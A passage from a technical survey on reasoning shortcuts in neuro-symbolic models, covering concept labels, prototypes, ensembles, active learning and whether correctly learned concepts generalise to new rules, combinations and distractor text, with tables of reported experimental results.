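They also prove that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every example of that concept. The proof assumes separability, meaning that all pictures of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype, so one label determines how the whole group is read. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, which form visible groups, but much less certain for a concept such as "the road ahead is clear".

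To check whether the prototypes helped or only the labelled pictures did, the researchers pre-trained ordinary networks on the same pictures plus more than 150 altered copies.

| Task and system | No concept labels | Pre-training on labelled pictures | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Digit pairs, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Coloured shapes, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
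| Driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the coloured shapes, the labelled pictures account for nearly all the improvement. On the digits, prototypes add a lot. The driving result is weak, although the paper presents it as a significant improvement. It used 126 images with all 21 concepts labelled, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels, and the score of 0.16 has a standard deviation of 0.15. (DeepProbLog did much better on this data set in the 2023 experiment described earlier, so the setups evidently differ.)

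Leaving even one concept unlabelled lowers the score sharply. The method places an unlabelled concept's prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On the coloured shapes, which have three shapes and three colours, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combine prototypes with a search through possible readings. Before training, a solver lists concept combinations that satisfy the rule. For each example, the method keeps several candidates that give the right label and weights them in proportion to

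p(z | x)^(1/γ)

where p comes from the prototypes and γ is a temperature. Suppose the label is 10 and the candidates (4, 6), (2, 8) and (6, 4) have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. At γ = 1 their weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. At γ = 0.5 they are 82%, 9% and 9%. The network then learns to call the first picture a 4 with probability 0.6 or 0.82.

Galván-López and colleagues say this removes the need to design a loss for each task. The candidate list takes the place of the logical loss, so the effort goes into building a good list instead. The method is also close to expectation-maximisation (EM). With a complete list and γ = 1, the weights are the exact posterior, and as γ approaches zero the method becomes hard EM.

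They compared it with the same search without prototypes and with their own rerun of the 2025 method using the Semantic Loss. The table gives concept accuracy in percent over ten runs, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Search without prototypes | 2025 prototypes, rerun | Prototypes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | 26.6 ± 10.6 | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 96.4 ± 6.3 |
| 4 × 4 sudoku boards | 27.1 ± 20.3 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
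| Coloured shapes | – | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 2.2 |

Searching through more solutions without information about what a digit looks like didn't help. The rerun also checks the earlier paper, which reported 98% ± 1% accuracy on the digit pairs. Galván-López and colleagues report that some of their runs ended in shortcuts. One labelled picture per digit therefore appears less dependable than the 2025 result suggested, though it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the random starts, the settings or the test pairs.

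Their explanation of why the new method works is less convincing. They removed one part of the method at a time, tested it on sudoku, and say that removing the prototypes did the most damage. Removing the prototypes lowered the F1 score for classifying boards as valid or invalid from 88.5 to 32.0, but keeping only one candidate per board lowered it to 2.7. Digit accuracy was 90.0% without the prototypes and 73.0% with a single candidate. Keeping several candidates was therefore at least as important. The new method took about half as long per pass through the sudoku data as the 2025 method, but nobody has reported results for it on driving scenes.

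### Human explanations as partial labels

People can also supply part of the reason by marking what matters in an input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used marks for what does not matter, in a paper also called *Right for the Right Reasons*. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ Σ_d (a_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

Here a_d is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would change the prediction. In the X-ray example, a radiologist could mark the corner containing the metal token as irrelevant, and training would make the prediction insensitive to that corner. Ross and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade corresponded to the digit's label in training but not in testing.

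The penalty removes only the patterns that somebody notices. If scans from one hospital are also slightly darker, the model can use the brightness instead of the token. The penalty doesn't help with misread digits either. A classifier that labels every 4 as a 3 may be using the right pen strokes, and marks on the input only show which parts matter, not which label is correct.

Marking the relevant words in a text has the same limit but still helps a rationale model, whose hidden step is only a selection of words. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) combined many documents that had only a class label with a few in which people had also marked the evidence. The paper reported substantial gains from as few as a hundred marked documents. Marked documents also make a code harder to learn, since the selection of an extractor that keeps only full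 stops won't match the marks.

Written explanations can name the concept as well as point to it. In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020), Zhou, Hu and colleagues treated the explanation as z and used human explanations for only a small part of the data. One model generated explanations for the other examples and another used them to predict the label. They trained the two models alternately, using a version of expectation-maximisation. This method still judges generated explanations only by the labels, so it can keep a misleading explanation that helps the prediction.

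These methods predate current language models, but later results also suggest that a few examples can have a large effect. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a few dozen written chains of reasoning were enough to make a language model's answers depend more on its reasoning. A stronger model wrote those chains, which is cheaper than asking people to write them. A model could also supply concept labels more cheaply than people, but Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on images and text misidentified even basic visual concepts.

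### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it changes | What someone has to supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Data about z | Up to every combination of concepts | Unlabelled combinations |
| Prototypes | Data about z and the extractor | At least one example per concept | Concepts that don't form groups |
| Second task | The rule | A second label for each example | Readings that fit both tasks |
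| Extra knowledge | The rule | True facts that separate the concepts | Wrong or uninformative facts |
| Separate processing | The functions the extractor can learn | A way to isolate each object | Consistent renaming, such as the flip |
| Reconstruction or entropy | The loss | More computation and tuning | Shuffled concepts |
| Marks on the input | The loss | Time to mark examples | Right place, wrong name |

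For the digit pairs, prototypes needed the fewest labels of the remedies that worked. The training set in the rerun had 6,720 pairs, so labelling every 4 and 9 would take roughly 2,700 labels if all digits were equally common, while the prototypes used ten. On driving scenes, even 2,646 concept labels left the score at 0.16, and Marconato and colleagues list no remedy that has removed all shortcuts there. Concept labels are also not enough if the model learns the rule too, as shown in the section on concept bottlenecks.

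### Leaving the model uncertain

If no practical remedy separates two concepts, the model can at least be unsure about them. A driving model trained only on "stop" and "go" would ideally report a 50% chance of a red light and a 50% chance of a pedestrian when it sees one of them. An engineer would then know not to reuse these two concepts in an ambulance. Ordinary training usually produces a confident answer instead, because a model that consistently confuses the two concepts can still fit the labels perfectly.

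Many systems can't express the right kind of uncertainty because they assume that the concepts are independent given the input. As an earlier section showed for exclusive-or, such a model can't divide its probability between 10 and 01 without also giving some to 00 and 11. Training penalises the resulting wrong labels and pushes the model towards a single reading. The overview cites a proof that the same happens with most inference rules. The earlier driving example is an exception, because a model that is certain the light is red can remain unsure about the pedestrian.

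An ensemble avoids the problem by averaging the outputs of several extractors. Given an input whose bits are 10, one extractor might predict 10 and another 01. Even if each extractor treats the bits as independent, the average gives half the probability to each of these pairs and none to 00 or 11. BEARS, a 2024 method, adds a loss term that pushes the extractors towards different shortcuts. They should still agree on any concept that the labels determine, so the ensemble stays confident about it.

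A single model can do the same if it fills in concepts one at a time. For example, it could choose the first bit at random and then set the second to the opposite. NeSyDM, a later method, uses a diffusion model that starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM's confidence matches its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's does, and only one model has to be trained.

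Song and Hoehndorf ran BEARS with one member and with three, which gives a separate check. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Task | Calibration error, one member | Calibration error, three members | Concept F1, one member | Concept F1, three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, six concepts | 0.326 | 0.184 | 0.330 | 0.291 |
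| Digit sums | 0.170 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.240 |
| Digit sums, few pairs | 0.233 | 0.118 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| Three binary digits | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.728 | 0.521 |

On three of the four tasks, the ensemble was considerably less overconfident, but its concepts either barely improved or got worse. This is expected of a method that reports ambiguity without resolving it. The ensemble had only three members, while the overview recommends five to ten, so these results may understate the benefit. All the members may still learn the same shortcut.

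### Choosing which labels to ask for

Uncertainty also shows where a concept label would be most useful. In active learning, a person labels the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. An ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor is poorly suited to choosing these examples because it can assign high confidence to the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that requesting labels for concepts on which an ensemble's predictions differ reduces the number of labels needed.

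For small tasks, a solver can list the remaining readings and pick the question that separates them best. Takemura and colleagues prove limits on how many answers this takes. If N readings fit the labels and each question has r possible answers, identifying the true reading takes at least

⌈log_r N⌉

questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. With the two digit sums from earlier, 60 readings fit and a digit has 10 possible values, so the minimum is two questions. Two are also enough. Learning what a 4 is determines the 5 and leaves 6 readings, and learning what a 3 is determines the 2. After adding the third example, 4 + 3 = 7, one question is enough.

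The minimum isn't always achievable. For an unrestricted extractor on exclusive-or, there are 16 readings and four possible answers, so the formula gives two questions. But the label already narrows the possible answers for each bit pair to two, so identifying the true reading takes all four questions. Takemura and colleagues also show that it is always enough to ask about every kind of input on which the readings disagree.

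These numbers count kinds of input, such as "pictures of a 4", not individual pictures. Labeling one picture of a 4 is enough for all of them only if the network treats them alike. Prototypes rely on the same assumption.

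## Whether the right reason carries over to new data

Concept labels and the other remedies take effort and may not improve predictions on familiar data. In the 2023 driving experiments by Marconato and colleagues, adding concept labels to DeepProbLog's training lowered its action score on ordinary test data from 71.4 to 68.2. A better reason to want correct concepts is that they might keep working when conditions change.

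How much they help depends on what changes in the new data. The table shows this for a model that adds two digits and reads both correctly in all its training pictures.

| Change | Example | What the correct concepts guarantee | What else the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Multiply the digits instead of adding them | Correct inputs for the new rule | The new rule itself |
| New combination | A 4 next to a 5, if training never paired them | Correct digits, but only if the extractor reads each picture separately | A rule that covers the new pair |
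| New appearance | Digits in pencil on lined paper | Nothing | An extractor that still works on such pictures |

The last row has no guarantee because the extractor was only correct on pictures like those in training. (Generative classifiers, covered earlier, sometimes cope better with this kind of change.)

### A new rule over the same concepts

An extractor that flips both bits gets every exclusive-or label right. Suppose the rule changes to "and", which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1.

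| True bits | Bits the extractor reports | "And" of the true bits | "And" of the reported bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 00 | 1 | 0 |

If the four inputs are equally likely, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The size of the drop depends on the rule. With flipped bits, 4 of the 16 rules that turn two bits into a label still give the right label on every input, 8 give it on half the inputs, and 4, including "output the first bit", give it on none. A correct extractor scores 100% with all 16.

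The same thing happens with digits. The experiment described earlier used the digit pairs 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A classifier can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get all three sums right. If the rule changes to multiplication, these readings give 0, 1 and 0 instead of the correct products 0, 0 and 3.

The ambulance from the first section is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency, but only if nobody is in the road. The table shows what it does in an emergency with each of the two wrong extractors from the section on counting shortcuts.

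| Scene | Right action | Extractor that swaps the concepts | Extractor that calls every hazard a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Go |

Each extractor leads to two mistakes in four scenes, but the second is more dangerous because both of its mistakes endanger a pedestrian, while only one of the first extractor's does.

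### Driving models under the ambulance rule

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues tested this change on computer-generated street scenes. They trained five kinds of model under ordinary traffic rules, then scored them under the ambulance rule. The concept bottleneck also received labels for the most safety-relevant concepts on about 700 examples. One of the networks without a bottleneck used CLIP, a model pre-trained on pictures and text. The scores are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs.

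| Model | Labels, ordinary rules | Concepts | Labels, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models did worse under the ambulance rule, as one would expect of models with poor concepts. But the models with better concepts did not do better. The concept bottleneck had the best concepts and the lowest score, while the network using CLIP had the worst concepts and the highest score. Of the two neuro-symbolic models, DeepProbLog had slightly better concepts but lost more accuracy.

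The bottleneck's learned rule may explain its poor result. Bortolotti and colleagues think its single linear layer was too simple to compute the labels, even under the ordinary rules. On puzzles about coloured shapes, the bottleneck again had the best concept score of the five models, 0.59, and the worst label score, 0.36.

The concept scores are also hard to compare. The two networks without a bottleneck don't output concepts, so the researchers extracted them afterwards with a method that can add noise. These networks also have no separate rule to replace, so their scores under the ambulance rule are weak evidence about their concepts. An average over all the concepts can hide the one confusion that matters here, between pedestrians and red lights. No model had a concept score above 0.61, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model with correct concepts would have done.

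### Questions about new pairs of objects

A model that has learned each concept may still fail when two of them appear together for the first time. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures of five letters or digits. The model answers questions such as "Is A left of B?", which combine two different characters from a set of 36 with one of four relations, giving 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, training pairs each first character with only one second character. Training then covers 144 questions, each with thousands of different pictures, and the test covers the other 4,896.

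They compared ordinary networks with neural module networks, which use one module for each object and one for the relation. In the tree layout, each object module receives the picture and the word for its object, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the first object's module passes its output to the second object's module, which passes its output to the relation module.

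| Model | Errors on the hardest version |
|---|---|
| Modules in a tree | Almost none |
| MAC, an ordinary network | 13.7% |
| FiLM, an ordinary network | 34.7% |
| Modules in a chain | Slightly fewer than by guessing |

The chain performed well when its training included every question, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. If A appears only with B, the modules in a chain can adapt to that pair instead of learning to find A and B separately. Five chain models trained the same way hardly agreed on the new questions, which suggests that those answers were close to random.

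*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out that the ordinary networks can't be compared directly with module networks, which have the advantage of being given the best layout beforehand.

### Learning the layout and the words

If nobody supplies the layout, it becomes another latent variable. Bahdanau and colleagues let the model choose between the tree and the chain by training on the sum

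p(yes) = p(tree) · p(yes | tree) + p(chain) · p(yes | chain)

where every term also depends on the picture and the question. The table shows the results on the hardest version for two types of module, Residual and Find.

| p(tree) before training | Residual: errors | Residual: p(tree) after training | Find: errors | Find: p(tree) after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
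| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.8% | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 1.00 |

Training never found the tree when it started out unlikely. This resembles the advantage that likely spurious programs have. The chain can presumably fit the 144 training questions too, so training on their labels would do little to shift the model from the chain to the tree.

With Residual modules and equal starting probabilities for the tree and chain layouts, the model generalised well, making few errors, although it never settled on either layout. A possible explanation is that if the tree has a probability of 0.56 and always gives the right answer with certainty, the right answer gets a total probability of at least 0.56, whatever the chain predicts.

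In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use. The model made 27.2% errors when each object had one partner in training, 2.8% with two partners and 0.2% with 18. To measure how well the two object modules divided the work, they used

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over k in {1, 2} of a(k, w) / (1 − a(k, R))

where X and Y are the object words, R is the relation word, and a(k, w) is the weight that object module k gives to word w. Suppose module 1 gives X, Y and R weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and module 2 gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Leaving out the relation word, module 1 gives X a share of 0.75 and module 2 gives Y a share of 0.875, so κ is 0.75. If both modules used only X, κ would be 0.

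Models with a higher κ generalised much better when each object had one partner, but with two partners, many models did well even with a κ of around 0.6. So a correct division of work between the modules mattered most when the training data covered the fewest combinations.

### Theories of generalising to new combinations

Recent theoretical work tries to prove when recovering the latent variables is enough to generalize to new data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies language models that learn reasoning traces produced by a hidden hierarchy of modules. It defines success as matching the true distribution on a larger set of combinations than the training data contain. It gives conditions under which the data determine the hierarchy, up to an equivalent description, and under which recovering the hierarchy leads to success on the new combinations.

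*Learning by Analogy* (2025) relies on sparse causal models, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. To see why sparsity helps, suppose a label depends on six concepts with ten values each, which gives a million combinations. If the rule consists of three parts that each use two of the concepts, and the way to combine the parts is known, training only has to cover 100 combinations for each part.

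The model still has to find the right variables. Some earlier results could identify only groups of latent variables, and the variables within a group might remain mixed together. *Learning by Analogy* uses additional information, such as known discrete concepts, to identify each variable separately. These guarantees apply only when their conditions hold, which is hard to check on real data because nobody has observed the latent variables.

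### The right latent variable with the wrong rule

Identifying z does not help if the model then uses it badly. For example, the concept bottleneck discussed earlier did badly on a kind of digit pair missing from its training data, even with every concept labelled.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In-context learning means solving a new case from a few solved examples in the input, without any change to the model's parameters. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6. The latent variable is the multiplier, 3, so the answer for 10 is 30. A model could instead copy the answer of the most similar example, which would give 6. This shortcut works well only for numbers close to the examples.

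The researchers built a transformer that could not take this shortcut. One part condensed the examples into a short vector, and another part received only that vector and the new case. They trained this bottleneck model and a standard transformer with the same number of parameters from scratch, on tasks that included regression, classification, visual puzzles and predicting the effects of switching off genes. For regression and classification, the unfamiliar test cases were spread three times as widely as the training cases. For the visual puzzles and gene predictions, the tests used new combinations of familiar parts of z.

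The bottleneck brought no significant benefit. On regression, both models did much worse on unfamiliar cases, and the standard transformer lost slightly less accuracy. On the other tasks, both models generalised fairly well.

To find out why, Mittal and colleagues checked the two parts of the bottleneck model separately. On most tasks, a simple linear readout could recover the true z from the vector, and training the model to predict z directly hardly improved its answers. But when they replaced the learned rule with the true one, such as multiplying by z, the model did far better on unfamiliar cases and solved most of the tasks. The extractor had worked, but the model failed because its learned rule was accurate only for the range of cases in the training data.

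Regression on data generated by a small neural network was an exception. In this task, z consists of all that network's weights, which are hard to infer from a few examples, and supplying the true rule did not help.

The bottleneck made the model easier to explain. Editing the vector to represent a different z could change the prediction to the one implied by the new z, which was not possible with the standard transformer. On many tasks, the model's z was correct and its predictions depended on z in the right way, but this did not make the model more accurate on unfamiliar cases.

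### Distracting text and rationale models

A rationale model should be able to ignore irrelevant text. Suppose someone adds "The wine smelled awful" to a favourable beer review. If the extractor still selects the same words about the beer, the predictor receives the same evidence and outputs the same label. If the extractor selects the new sentence, that sentence can mislead the predictor and may also replace the real evidence.

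*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested rationale models by adding misleading text of this kind at test time. The models showed some promise, but the results varied considerably with the wording and position of the added text. Training on human-marked rationales didn't reliably make the models more robust. Training that also included added text improved performance by up to 4.9%. The results depended on whether the extractor left out the added text, which a model may never learn to do if its training texts contain no such distractions.

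A correct label on altered text also doesn't prove that the model used the same reason as before. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes an attack that inserts trigger words to change which words the extractor selects without changing the prediction. Models trained on human-marked rationales were vulnerable too. Training the models to resist attacks on their predictions did not significantly protect their rationales.

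### Explanations in the prompt

Written explanations can make a language model more robust, but it isn't clear that they help because they are correct. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave language models eight labelled examples before each question. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A second task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning.

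They compared three kinds of prompt. One contained only labels, another added an explanation of each correct label, and the third added an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The table shows average accuracy over eight test sets designed so that relying on superficial patterns fails, and over two sets that resemble the examples.

| Model | New data: labels only | New data: correct label explained | New data: every label explained | Familiar data: labels only | Familiar data: every label explained |
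|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

Explaining every label worked best on the new data for all five models, although four of them lost accuracy on familiar data. Honda and Oka suggest that following the patterns in the examples works well on familiar data, and that the generated explanations can lead a model away from those patterns.

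The extra benefit probably comes from making the model compare the arguments for each answer before it chooses. It can't come from giving the model only correct reasons, because in the main task at least two of the three explanations for each example argue for a wrong label. Explaining only the correct label added little to what GPT-4o could do by itself. On the three hardest test sets, its average accuracy was 68.2% with such explanations, 68.8% with only labelled examples and an instruction to think step by step, and 70.9% with explanations for every label. Honda and Oka measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether the models' written reasoning was faithful.

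### What has to hold for a correct reason to help

The predicted label for a new input must be right if the extractor gets z right, the rule is right for that z, and z contains everything the true label depends on. Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Small errors in the extractor can add up. If it gets each of 21 concepts right 97% of the time on new street scenes, and the errors are independent, it gets all 21 right only 53% of the time. A rule that uses just two of the concepts would still receive the right values 94% of the time, so the harm also depends on how many concepts the task requires.

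The old rule may be wrong for the new data even if the extractor is perfect. A car that correctly recognises a red light will still make a mistake if it moves to a place where drivers may turn right on red and nobody updates its rule.

z may also leave out information that a new task needs. The ambulance rule depends on whether there is an emergency, which was not among the original driving concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to add it. A model that passes on only the identity of each digit can't be used to find the digits written in blue ink. An ordinary network may still have the colour somewhere in its internal features, so for this kind of change, its messier representation can be more useful than a correct but narrow z.

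When a model fails on new data, replacing its extracted concepts or its learned rule with the true ones can help locate the fault, provided that the true ones are available for some test cases. If the true concepts correct the labels, the extractor was at fault. If the true rule corrects them, as in most of the tasks that Mittal and colleagues studied, the learned rule was at fault. If the labels are still wrong with both replacements, the concepts do not contain enough information to determine them.
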